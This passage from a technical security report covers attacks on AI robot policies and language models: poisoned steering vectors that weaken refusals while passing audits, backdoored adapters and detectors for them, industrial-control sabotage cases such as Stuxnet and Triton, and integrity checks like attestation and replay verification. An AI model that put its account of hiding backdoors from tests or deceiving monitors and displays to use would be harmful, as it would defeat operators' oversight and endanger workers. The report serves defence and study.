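A warehouse operator that trains an adapter in-house on its own recordings no longer has to trust an outside adapter author, but it still has to trust the publisher of the base model. It is uncertain how far the published success rates apply to other models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran attacks on language models under common conditions in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, and found that some weight-editing attacks were much less effective on newer models. A backdoor method that earlier work had reported as nearly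 perfect on large models failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

### Shared steering files

A shared steering file can contain a finished vector or the pairs of texts from which the user computes one. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) describes how people exchange these files today. The popular program llama.cpp loads a downloaded vector with a single option, Hugging Face hosts ready-made vectors for several open models, and the company Goodfire has sold steering as a service. These examples all involve language models, and people still exchange steering files much less than they exchange models and adapters.

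In one threat model, the attacker publishes a bundle containing texts, a steering vector computed from them, a recommended strength and a certificate. The user can read the texts, recompute the vector from them, confirm that it matches the published one and try it on a few harmless prompts. Small changes to the texts' wording turn the vector partly toward a direction that weakens the model's refusals.

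Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The vectors were advertised as making the model answer in Spanish, in French, in lower-case letters or with bold text. With a poisoned vector, the models complied with 20 to 55% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the advertised behaviour. With a clean vector at the same strength, they complied with fewer than 11% in seven of the eight combinations and 25% in the eighth. Poisoning hardly weakened the advertised behaviour. In the two combinations where that behaviour changed most, the poisoned vector produced it more reliably than the clean one.

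Unlike an adapter, a steering vector pushes the same way on every input, but the consequences differ. Weakened refusals, for example, don't matter when someone asks for a recipe in Spanish. A fixed vector can therefore pass a trial on harmless prompts without a trigger, because the trial doesn't include the kind of request on which the vector does damage.

The certificate correctly showed that the vector came from the texts, but the texts were poisoned. The researchers also used a language model to audit the texts, and it flagged 17 of 960 poisoned ones. The auditor had flagged every openly harmful prompt in a control set and none of the clean texts, so it was working properly and the poisoned texts did look harmless.

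A geometric defence did better: before loading the vector, the user removes the refusal-weakening direction from it, using the same subtraction that removes a direction from a layer's output. On average, this closed about 82% of the gap between the poisoned and clean vectors. For instance, if a poisoned vector raised compliance from 5% to 55%, the defence would bring it down to 14%. The advertised behaviour changed by at most 9 percentage points. In the strongest case, the researchers simulated an attacker who knew that users would reject any vector too closely aligned with the refusal-weakening direction, and this attacker kept less than a tenth of the gain.

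The defence works because a single known direction largely controls refusal in these models, and researchers can estimate it from lists of harmful and harmless prompts. A warehouse operator would first have to decide which harms to prevent, such as crushed cartons or overly fast swings, and then find a direction for each in its own robot's policy. The steering experiments on robots suggest that this is possible for speed and height, at least roughly. The language-model study does not show how a robot would behave with a poisoned file.

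The backdoored sparse autoencoders described earlier pose a similar risk, also shown only in text models. Ahlers and colleagues found that the altered file without a trigger added the unrequested line to a median of about 88 to 92% of programs, depending on the model. Only one of the three models showed a large drop in a standard quality score.

### Checking where a file came from

Provenance is the record of who made a file and how. Someone who downloads an adapter can use the public checksum to confirm that the base model is the published one. But, as Lelle points out, they cannot independently verify who made the adapter, what data it was trained on or how it was trained. A digital signature would identify only the publisher, as with runtime extensions.

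Provenance is still useful. A named supplier with a contract has more to lose than an anonymous account, and an operator who learns of a bad file can find every robot that used it. Provenance does not help when the supplier is honest but someone else has tampered with the training data. The poisoned steering texts escape detection in the same way, even with a certificate issued honestly.

### Scanning the weights and probing the behaviour

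Lelle trained adapters that turn a small language model into a filter for prompts meant to hijack other AI systems. Some had a backdoor that let such a prompt through when it carried a trigger. Lelle compared two ways of finding the backdoored adapters. The weight scan measures the size of the change an adapter makes to each matrix and checks how much these sizes vary. The behavioural probe adds a series of phrases to test prompts and checks whether any phrase changes the answers unusually often.

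*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduced each adapter to 20 numbers that describe its changes at one layer and trained a simple classifier on them.

| Check | Text model | Backdoored adapters caught |
|---|---|---|
| Lelle, weight scan | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 30 of 30 |
| Lelle, best of 19 weight measures | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 9 of 19 |
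| Lelle, probe with phrases related to the trigger | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 30 of 30 |
| Lelle, probe with no related phrases | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 25 or 26 of 30, depending on the measure |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, weight classifier | Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 2 to 3 billion parameters | 50 of 50 for each model |

Lelle's weight scan takes less than a second on an ordinary processor and requires no guess about the trigger, but it doesn't work everywhere. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the random starting point of training affected the sizes it measures more than the backdoor did. The scan's AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one) was 1.0 on the small model and about 0.65 on the large one. Guessing would give 0.5. The adapter's rank also mattered, since a threshold set at rank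 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

The behavioural probe transferred better. Thresholds from the small model also separated clean from backdoored adapters in snapshots of the larger Qwen model and a small Llama model. The probe's weakness is that it depends on the choice of phrases. When the trigger was quite different and the test included no related phrase, one of Lelle's two measures did not separate the adapters, and the other clearly flagged two of three.

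Lelle had only four clean adapters for the small model and set the thresholds so that none of them was flagged. A fifth could easily have scored higher, so the false-alarm rate is largely unknown. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues wrongly flagged none of the 50 clean adapters in each final test. But they trained a separate classifier for each model family on 500 labelled adapters, used the same two kinds of trigger in training and testing, and assumed an attacker who does not know about the detector. To build such a scanner for a VLA, an operator would first have to make hundreds of clean and malicious robot adapters.

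The two studies also disagree about what a backdoor looks like in the weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected the change to be concentrated in a few strong directions, and measures of this concentration helped their classifier. Lelle found that most such measures performed near chance and that larger changes spread over many matrices were a better sign of a backdoor. Both may be right about the adapters they trained, which is a reason to doubt that any scanner will work on a kind of model that wasn't used to develop it.

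In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a very small code-writing model. The language model caught 40 of 47 backdoored models whose layers had been fully retrained, with false alarms on 7 of 320 clean ones, but it caught none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. It caught 41 of the same 48 adapters when the page instead listed the words that the adapter made more likely than the base model did on six example tasks.

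Bulut's result shows that a backdoored adapter can leave signs in a model's output even when the trigger is absent. The model still writes the right answer, but the wrong one has become slightly more likely, and checking only the final answer misses the difference. Robot policies that output action tokens have similar probabilities to compare. A flow-matching policy has no such probabilities, so engineers would have to fix its starting noise and compare its motions with and without the adapter. None of these three studies tested either comparison on a robot or against an attacker who designs a backdoor to evade it.

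### Why passing ordinary task tests does not clear a file

In Lelle's experiments, a clean adapter classified 95.7% of 116 ordinary test prompts correctly. An adapter whose backdoor worked every time classified 94.8% correctly, which is one prompt fewer. Xie and Wei-Kocsis's robots and Zhou and colleagues' VLAs also did most of their ordinary work as before.

More testing of the same kind doesn't fix this. The 3,000 test picks that would probably reveal a rare random error won't reveal a backdoor if its trigger never appears during the test, because the backdoor causes errors only when the trigger is present. The attacker can also run the usual tests before publishing the file and release only a version that passes.

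Backdoors are harder to notice in robots because robots often fail anyway. In Zhou and colleagues' hardest real-world task, putting an object into a box, the unaltered arm succeeded in 18% of runs. An engineer who saw the backdoored arm fail at this task with the trigger in view would have no reason to suspect a backdoor. Backdoors are easier to notice in a policy that rarely fails, so making a robot more reliable also improves the operator's chance of catching one.

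Useful tests vary conditions that ordinary tests hold constant, such as the wording of instructions, the objects in the scene, the lighting and the camera view. Engineers can compare the results with those of the base model or the last approved adapter rather than with a pass mark. They can also include the situations in which an error would do most damage, as Aidakhmetov and colleagues recommend for steering files. These tests do not cover every possible trigger. A team with little time would do better to load fewer outside files and watch for triggered behaviour while the robot works.

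## What attacks on industrial control systems have shown

Nobody has publicly reported an attack on a working robot's activations, but attackers have been secretly changing industrial controllers for more than 15 years. The PLC that runs the warehouse's conveyor is an industrial controller. Its program, called control logic, runs many times a second and consists of rules an engineer can read, such as "if the water is above 4 metres, stop the pump". Engineers often write these rules in ladder logic, a graphical language. Plant operators rarely look at the rules or the machinery. They watch a display that gets its readings from the PLC, so an attacker who controls the PLC may control both the process and what the operators see of it.

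### Stuxnet, discovered in 2010

Stuxnet was malware built to damage the uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The plant's control network had no internet connection. The attackers first infected several Iranian companies, some of which supplied control equipment, apparently expecting a laptop or USB drive to carry the malware inside. Stuxnet exploited four previously unknown flaws in Windows, an unusually large number for one piece of malware.

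Stuxnet added its own logic to the plant's Siemens PLCs. One version occasionally made the centrifuges spin at damaging speeds, and another interfered with their valves. Ralph Langner, a German control-system engineer who analysed the code, found that the valve version recorded readings during normal operation and played them back during the attack, so the operators' displays looked normal. The security company Symantec found that the malware also hid the added logic from engineers who opened a PLC's program on an infected computer.

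The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated from inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran's president later admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Nobody outside the plant knows how many of the centrifuges Stuxnet broke, because this type often failed anyway. An antivirus company in Belarus, not the plant's control room, discovered the malware in June 2010 while investigating a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting.

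### Triton, 2017

In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such controllers shut down a plant when a pressure or temperature crosses a limit. According to the security company FireEye, the attackers gained remote access to the computer that engineers used to program the controllers. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block new programs, but the plant had left it in the position that allowed them.

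The plant shut itself down in June, which the operators took for a mechanical fault, and again in August, when they called in investigators. Nobody was hurt, and the operators saw no false readings. FireEye found that the controllers had stopped the process in August because their redundant processors, which run the same program and compare results, failed a consistency check.

In an indictment unsealed in 2022, US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian research institute and alleged that the malware was meant to let the plant run unsafely while the safety system appeared normal. The evidence for that aim comes from the malware's design, because the shutdowns exposed the attackers before they caused physical damage. The plant avoided damage because of both the redundant processors and a mistake in the malware.

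### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, attackers sabotaged at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes how they got in. Each farm had a firewall that also allowed remote access from the internet with only a password. Many of the controllers behind the firewalls still had their default passwords.

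The attackers installed corrupted firmware, a device's built-in software, on some controllers and deleted the files on others. In two cases they also disabled relays that protect equipment from electrical faults. The grid company's operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity. Some controllers could check the digital signature of new firmware, but nobody had switched this feature on, and a known flaw would have let the attackers bypass it anyway.

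On the same day, attackers tried to erase the computers of a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers, but security software blocked the attempt. CyberScoop's *After major Poland energy grid cyberattack, CISA issues warning to U.S. audience* reports that Polish investigators found significant overlap with infrastructure used by a hacking group linked to the Russian government.

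An incident at a smaller heating plant, which serves about 50,000 people, was less obvious, and CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* took more than three months of investigation. The attackers had moved from a wind farm, through the grid company's private mobile network for its equipment, to a controller at the plant that still had its default password. They studied the plant's network for a week. Then, according to the staff, they switched PLCs to stop mode and set a password that kept the operators from restarting them. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down at about 7 a.m.

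Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant assumed one of them had made a mistake and reported the shutdown for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew what was happening elsewhere that morning. The operators restored the PLCs quickly enough that customers did not lose heat or electricity. But they began the repairs at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, and resetting the PLCs erased the logs stored on them.

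### PLCs in the United States, 2026

The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), written with six other agencies, describes a campaign that has disrupted PLCs since at least March 2026. The attackers looked for PLCs connected directly to the internet and logged in with the manufacturers' programming software. They copied the project files, which hold a PLC's logic and settings, then changed or deleted some of the logic and altered the data on operators' displays.

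At one site, the attackers kept the logic that ran the equipment but added rules that overrode the instructions for staying within safe limits. The agencies also found that attackers had disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns during the campaign, so a process could become dangerous without warning. They report operational disruption and financial losses in a few cases, but no injuries.

A wave of attacks on water utilities began on 27 July and spread to at least seven states. According to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the attackers changed the PLCs' passwords and network addresses, which locked the operators out. Some utilities lost water pressure, and some had flooding. These changes would have been obvious to operators, but one organisation also found altered logic after noticing that the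 programs at several of its sites no longer matched.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) reports that the attacks affected more than 30 water systems in Minnesota alone and led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. US intelligence officials considered Iran the likely culprit in Minnesota but had not reached a firm conclusion, and the FBI did not name a culprit in its notice on the attacks. CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

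On 30 November, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a longer history of CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) describes a shift from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) notes that Unit 42 took that finding from CISA, one of the agencies behind the FBI's advisory, so it is weaker confirmation of the altered safety logic than an independent finding would be. Unit 42's own evidence is mainly about preparation. The group spent 18 months setting up rented servers with ordinary engineering software, so its connections could look like an engineer's. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026)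 adds that Unit 42 does not claim that any water became unsafe.

Attackers were already altering control logic as well as screens before 2026. The FBI reports that in the campaign that began in November 2023, CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 devices and replaced their control logic. The 2026 attacks are more selective, leaving the useful logic running and removing the protection around it. The warehouse contractor wants something similar, an arm that works normally most of the time.

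### Comparing control logic with activations

Control logic resembles a policy's weights more than its activations, because logic and weights are both stored and stay the same from one run to the next. An operator can keep an approved copy of either and compare it with the version in use. If an attacker changes the pump rule from 4 metres to 9, an engineer who compares the two programs will find the altered line and understand that the tank could overflow.

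Activations are more like a PLC's live values, such as the current water level or the time left on a timer. Attackers can change those too. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes tools that can write to a PLC's memory as well as to its program. An attacker who alters only a live value leaves the program untouched, so comparing the program with an approved copy won't reveal the change. For the same reason, a checksum of a policy's weights won't detect altered activations.

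Despite this resemblance, activations are harder to check than readings from an industrial control system. An engineer who doubts a reported water level of 3.2 metres can walk to the tank and read a gauge, but there is no equivalent way to check an activation. In the π0 example, the model produces about 29 million residual-stream values across all its layers each time it processes the scene. These values change whenever the camera image does, so there is no stored list of correct values that would reveal a steering vector's changes.

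Each input still has its own correct values, at least approximately. A replay check finds them by repeating the computation on a trusted computer, so the operator has to compute a new reference for every call instead of storing one.

| What an attacker might change | Same from run to run? | What to compare it with | What a difference tells an engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control logic | Yes | An approved copy of the program | Which rule changed, and usually what it does |
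| Weights and adapters | Yes | An approved copy or its checksum | That the file changed, but rarely how the robot will behave |
| A PLC's live values | No | A separate gauge or sensor | Which reading is wrong, and by how much |
| Activations | No | A new computation from the same inputs | That the computation changed, but rarely how the robot will behave |

Readable logic also helps attackers. Those in the 2026 campaign could copy a project file and look for the instructions that kept the process safe. Someone who copies a policy's weights can't simply look up what makes the arm swing faster, and would need to run experiments like those of the researchers who steered robots. Unreadable activations therefore make tampering harder to plan as well as to recognise.

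Engineers can check control logic line by line, but only if they have a trustworthy way to read it. At Natanz, an engineer could have compared every line with the approved program and found no difference, because the infected computer hid the added lines. A policy server that computes its own checksum has the same weakness, since a compromised server could report the expected value.

### Weak passwords and rare exploits

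Of these attacks, only Stuxnet is known to have depended on several previously unknown flaws. The Polish attackers made heavy use of default passwords, and the American PLCs were reachable from the internet, often with weak passwords or none. After the Polish attack, CISA warned that default passwords are a weakness in many suppliers' products, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*.

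*OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on a poll of nearly 700 professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The share of organisations with an incident in their industrial systems rose from 22% to 34% in a year. Stolen or misused credentials and ransomware were the most common types, at 31% each. These figures cover only the incidents that people noticed. Attackers who use rare exploits may be more likely to escape notice, so the known cases probably understate how often attackers use them.

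This lesson applies fully to robots because it concerns how attackers get in rather than what they change. The LeRobot server, which accepted messages without checking who had sent them, had much the same problem as an exposed PLC. The FBI warns that when an outside firm sets up many customers' networks in a similar way, attackers who break into one can use the same method on the rest. If the warehouse's integrator uses the same support password at 20 sites, a leak at one exposes the policy servers at all 20.

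The controller at the Polish heating plant was not on the internet, but any device on the grid company's private mobile network could reach it. CERT Polska recommends treating such a network like the internet if the operator cannot verify its security. The same caution applies to a modem that the integrator fitted for remote support, even if the operator was told the line was private.

### Displays and independent evidence

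At Natanz, operators could not tell from their displays whether the centrifuges were running normally, because the readings came through controllers that the attackers had altered. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, described the same danger in the American attacks: screens look normal, no alarm sounds, and the process can become unsafe without anyone knowing.

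In the warehouse, the equivalent display is a dashboard where the policy server reports its model version, steering setting and recent actions. An intruder who controls the server can falsify all of these. A second camera doesn't help if its images also go through the server before anyone sees them.

Independent evidence has to reach people by a route that the server cannot alter. For example, the arm's controller could send its joint positions directly to a separate logging computer, or an overhead camera could have its own recorder. A scale at the end of the conveyor could reveal cartons with missing items. These sources record what the arm did, and an engineer can understand them without knowing what any activation means. They don't explain why the arm did it, because an altered activation, a changed weight and a worn gripper could all lead to the same dropped box.

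An independent record of what the machine physically did matters more for robots than for PLCs, because an engineer who distrusts a policy's dashboard can't judge the policy by reading its activations. With a PLC, the engineer can connect a clean laptop and read the logic.

### Safety systems as targets

Triton showed that attackers will target the equipment meant to limit damage when something else fails. The attackers in the Polish case disabled protection relays, and those in the American campaign removed alarms and shutdowns from ordinary PLCs. The NSA and its partner agencies reported in August 2026 that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens PLCs, including PLC models that serve as safety controllers. The agencies describe this activity so far as reconnaissance and preparation rather than damage.

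The warehouse operator therefore can't assume that an attacker will stop at the policy server. If the same administrator's account opens both the server and the safety controller, an attacker who steals its password can get into both. A physical key switch adds protection that a remote intruder can't remove, as long as someone turns it back after each update. The FBI also recommends checking the program before turning the key, because the switch protects whatever is loaded, including malicious logic.

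This lesson still applies even though activations differ from control logic. A robot's safety controller runs a small program with fixed rules, which engineers can compare with an approved copy. A team with limited time can verify that program much more thoroughly than millions of activations. The program still limits the arm when nobody has noticed that the policy was altered, as long as the attacker can't rewrite the program's rules.

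### Unexplained faults

Staff at the Saudi plant mistook the first shutdown for a mechanical fault, and staff at the Polish heating plant blamed their contractors. Engineers at Maroochy Shire had spent weeks looking for ordinary faults. Each of these assumptions was reasonable, because equipment failures and contractor mistakes are far more common than attacks.

This lesson is harder to apply to robots, which fail more often than safety controllers do. Suppose the warehouse arm makes 10,000 picks a day and normally fails at 2% of them, or about 200. Chance alone typically moves that count up or down by about 14, so nobody would notice if an attacker caused one extra error in every thousand picks, or 10 a day. Over 30 days, the attacker would add 300 failures to a normal total of 6,000, which chance typically moves by only about 77. The increase would then stand out, but only if the products,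 lighting and software had stayed much the same.

Engineers can't investigate 200 failures a day as possible attacks, but they can investigate faults that an ordinary inspection doesn't explain, clusters of similar errors, and lasting changes in the failure rate. CERT Polska became suspicious because it knew about attacks at other sites, which the heating plant's staff did not know about. If a warehouse reports strange faults to its integrator, and to the national computer emergency team when they remain unexplained, someone else might see a pattern.

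Like the water organisation that found differences between its sites, an operator with several warehouses can compare the software and settings on its policy servers, and how often similar arms fail at similar work. Two arms that share a server are a poor comparison, because an intruder on that server can affect both. An engineer would learn little from comparing two arms' activations directly, because the arms never see quite the same scene.

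### Known-good copies

The Polish heating plant recovered quickly because it had copies of its PLCs' logic. A warehouse likewise needs copies of everything that determines the policy's behaviour: the weights, the adapters, the steering settings, the runtime with its extensions, and the software that sends actions to the arm. It doesn't need a copy of the activations because they disappear after each call, so the danger is whatever keeps altering them.

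Restoring only the weights would leave a malicious runtime extension in place, and restoring a full server backup would bring the extension back if the backup was made after the break-in. The FBI therefore advises keeping backups offline and checking them for malicious logic before using them. An engineer can check control logic by reading the program, but for a policy, the operator has to rely on checksums recorded when the team approved each file and on how the robot performs in tests. A backdoor already in the approved model would match the checksum and be restored along with the model.

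An intruder who still has access when the operator restores a server can alter it again. Erasing the server before copying it can destroy the evidence of how the intruder got in, as the reset did with the PLCs' logs in Poland. The operator should stop the arm, disconnect the server, copy its disk and memory if possible, and then reinstall the software. Copying the memory matters because altered weights or a malicious program may exist only there and disappear when the power goes off.

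This takes longer than a restart, and warehouse managers with orders to ship will be tempted to skip it. In the SANS survey that Muncaster describes, only 15% of respondents were fully able to keep critical operations going by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know whether they could. If staff have practised picking by hand, the warehouse can leave the server off until someone has examined it.

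## Checking the integrity of the inference pipeline

After restoring a policy server from approved copies, the operator still has to check that it keeps running them unaltered. This means checking whether the server loaded the right files, is running the right software, and did the computation correctly. A server can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, an intruder can alter an approved program while it runs, after it has loaded approved weights, and unaltered software can load an adapter that nobody approved.

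### Whether the server loaded the right files

A hash is a short number computed from the entire contents of a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash under a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, but an attacker can easily forge the simple checksums meant to catch copying errors. A computer that hashes a gigabyte a second needs 10 seconds to hash a policy with 5 billion parameters of 2 bytes each, which takes up 10 gigabytes.

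If an intruder can replace both the file and the recorded hash, comparing hashes won't reveal the change. Digital signatures solve this problem. Whoever approves the file signs its hash with a private key, and the server checks the signature with the matching public key. The intruder can't sign an altered file without the private key, so the operator should keep that key off the server, for example on a small hardware device in a locked drawer.

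A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved exactly this file. It doesn't show that the file is harmless, which scans and tests have to check, or that it is current. For example, an adapter that the team withdrew last year because it made the arm swing too far still has its signature.

The warehouse could therefore sign one numbered list of hashes instead of signing each file separately. The list would cover the base model, the adapter, the steering settings and the constants that convert the network's output into joint positions. This would prevent someone from combining approved files that the team never tested together. The server would refuse any list with a lower number than the last one it accepted.

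The server normally runs these checks once, when it loads the files, so they don't detect later changes to the copy in GPU memory.

### Whether the right software is running

Since a compromised server could report a false hash, the operator also has to check the server's software. Secure boot does this as the computer starts. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes the process on Jetson computers. Code built permanently into the chip checks the bootloader's signature, using keys tied to fuses that the builder can set only once. The bootloader then checks the program that loads the operating system.

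The robot's builder has to turn on secure boot. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide to Enable Secure Boot for Jetson Thor* warns that setting the fuses is irreversible. Some mistakes can also leave the board unusable, so a small team may be tempted to skip secure boot.

Secure boot may also stop checking before it reaches the policy. In *Secureboot Jetson orin agx testing*, the forum user elhamriothman reports altering a file on the system disk of a Jetson Orin. The board detected the change but started anyway, and someone replied that this was expected. The user had enabled only the later part of the boot chain and had not set the fuses. The policy's program, its runtime and any extensions are normally on that disk, so the operator needs to protect them further, for example with a read-only disk whose contents the operating system checks as it reads them.

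Attestation lets another machine find out which software a computer has loaded. It has four steps:

1. As the computer starts, protected hardware or firmware records a hash of each piece of software.
2. The checking machine sends a new random number.
3. The computer signs the hashes together with that number, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The checking machine verifies the signature and compares the hashes with an approved list.

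Secure boot can stop a computer from starting with the wrong software, while attestation lets another computer check a report of what software it started with. The report must include a random number chosen by the computer requesting it, which prevents an intruder from sending an old report. The arm's computer could use attestation to refuse action chunks from a server that fails the check.

According to NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM*, Jetson Thor and Orin computers include a firmware Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the component needed for such reports. The builder still has to set it up and decide how much of the software it records.

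An attestation report made at launch can become misleading. If an attacker exploits a flaw like LeRobot's an hour later, the attacker's code runs inside a program that the hardware has already recorded as approved, and a new report would list the same program. A server whose approved program includes a steering feature would also pass attestation, no matter which vector someone has loaded into it.

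*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes to address the steering problem with an attestation that covers the weights, the serving code, the sampling settings and the rules that change activations during a run. The server would sign and log every change to these rules, so the warehouse could see if someone had loaded a different vector. The proposal is for language models, and it depends on the serving program reporting its settings accurately.

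### Confidential computing and its limits

Confidential computing runs a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected region of the hardware whose memory the rest of the machine can't read or alter. It combines this isolation with attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that extends this protection from the processor to the GPU, covering the weights, activations and key-value cache. The GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

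Running the policy inside a protected region of the host machine shields its activations from an adversary who controls the machine but not the program in that region, such as a cloud provider's technician. It doesn't help when the adversary is inside that program. A malicious runtime extension that the operator installs with the policy would run in the protected region too.

Support for confidential computing varies by GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's H100, the first widely available GPU to offer it, encrypts traffic with the CPU but not its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, added both. On one multi-GPU Blackwell system, the B300, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that attestation can't yet cover the software that manages the connections between GPUs, or the routing tables that software sets. A robot policy that fits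 on one GPU avoids this gap.

Robot computers have less protection. According to a reply in the forum thread *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor*, the feature seems unsupported on Jetson Thor and is only for separate graphics cards. That is weak evidence, but a builder shouldn't assume that a Blackwell chip in a robot has the same protection as one in a data centre. The warehouse would probably need new hardware if its server uses a consumer card, because both the processor and the GPU must support the feature.

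*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon offer the building blocks for protected execution to customers who install their own software, but that their ready-made model services, Vertex AI and Bedrock, don't let customers verify it. The paper found no documentation of confidential inference from Anthropic or OpenAI. A robotics firm that wants to verify protected execution may therefore have to install and run its policy on a rented machine.

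Researchers have also broken the hardware protections that these reports rely on. In October 2025, a team from Purdue University, Georgia Tech and the firm Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD processors. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost under $1,000 and that the team extracted secret keys, in some cases including those that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, including one that runs AI on an NVIDIA GPU. SecurityWeek reports that the attack requires physical access, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix.

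Attestation is therefore better evidence against a remote intruder than against whoever owns or maintains the machine. The warehouse's contractor can reach the server's cabinet, so a lock on it still matters. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that NVIDIA keeps most parts of the design closed, so outsiders can't fully examine it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that attestation is only as reliable as the list of approved software. If nobody updates the list after a release, the right software fails the check, and staff may learn to ignore the alarm.

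### Checking the weights in memory

The memory check that Horvath and colleagues recommended against hardware faults, comparing the loaded weights with trusted values, can also reveal an intruder's changes.

When the server loads the weights, its software may merge an adapter into them, store the numbers less precisely or rearrange them for the GPU. Each of these steps changes the weights' hash, so the team has to load the approved files the same way on a trusted machine and compute the reference hash from the loaded weights.

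The server can check the weights a portion at a time while its GPU would otherwise be idle. If it checks 1% of the weights after each call and makes two calls a second, a full pass takes 50 seconds. An altered weight could therefore affect the arm for up to 50 seconds before the check reaches it, and the check would miss a change that someone reverses before then. Like a hash that the server computes itself, the result also needs support from attestation or hardware isolation.

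| Check | What a pass shows | When it applies | Later change it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the recorded one | When the server computes the hash | Any change to the file or the loaded copy afterwards |
| Signature | The holder of the key approved this exact file | When the server verifies it, usually at loading | The same changes as for a hash |
| Secure boot | The start-up software it covers had valid signatures | At start-up | An intrusion into software that is already running |
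| Attestation | The machine loaded software on the approved list | Usually at launch, even if the report comes later | Code that an attacker adds to a running program |
| Memory check | The loaded weights match the trusted values | Each time the check reaches them | A change between two checks |

None of these checks examines the activations.

### How a replay check works

A replay check repeats a call on a trusted machine. The server first has to commit to a record of its activations by sending the record somewhere the server can't later edit it. The full record would be too large. π0 produces about 29 million residual-stream values per call, which at 2 bytes each would fill about 10 terabytes a day for an arm that makes two calls a second. The server instead sends a fingerprint, a much smaller set of numbers computed from some of the activations.

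The procedure has five steps:

1. The server logs the inputs, random noise and software versions for the call.
2. It computes the fingerprint during the call and sends it immediately to a separate log.
3. A trusted machine with its own approved copy of the policy repeats the call from the logged inputs.
4. It computes the same kind of fingerprint from its own activations.
5. It measures how far apart the two fingerprints are and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a tolerance.

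The server has to commit before it knows which calls the trusted machine will repeat. Otherwise it could behave correctly only on those calls.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) recommends a separate verification server with isolated hardware and software. The server is meant to stop an intruder from smuggling a language model's weights out through its answers, but the arrangement suits robots too. The verification server can use simpler and slower software because the service doesn't have to wait for it. It can also refuse connections from office computers and remote-support accounts, which the policy server may need to accept.

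A variant recomputes only part of the network. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers, along with their hashes, and the customer recomputes selected blocks inside trusted hardware. This takes less computation than repeating the whole call and shows which block produced a mismatch, but it misses changes in blocks the customer didn't select.

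### Why exact matching usually fails

The simplest comparison would require every activation to match exactly. This usually fails because computers round each result, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

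A GPU divides each long sum among many small units. The order of addition depends on the type of GPU, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests the GPU processes together. A different order can give a slightly different sum, and these small differences pass from layer to layer and can change the output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a language model received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

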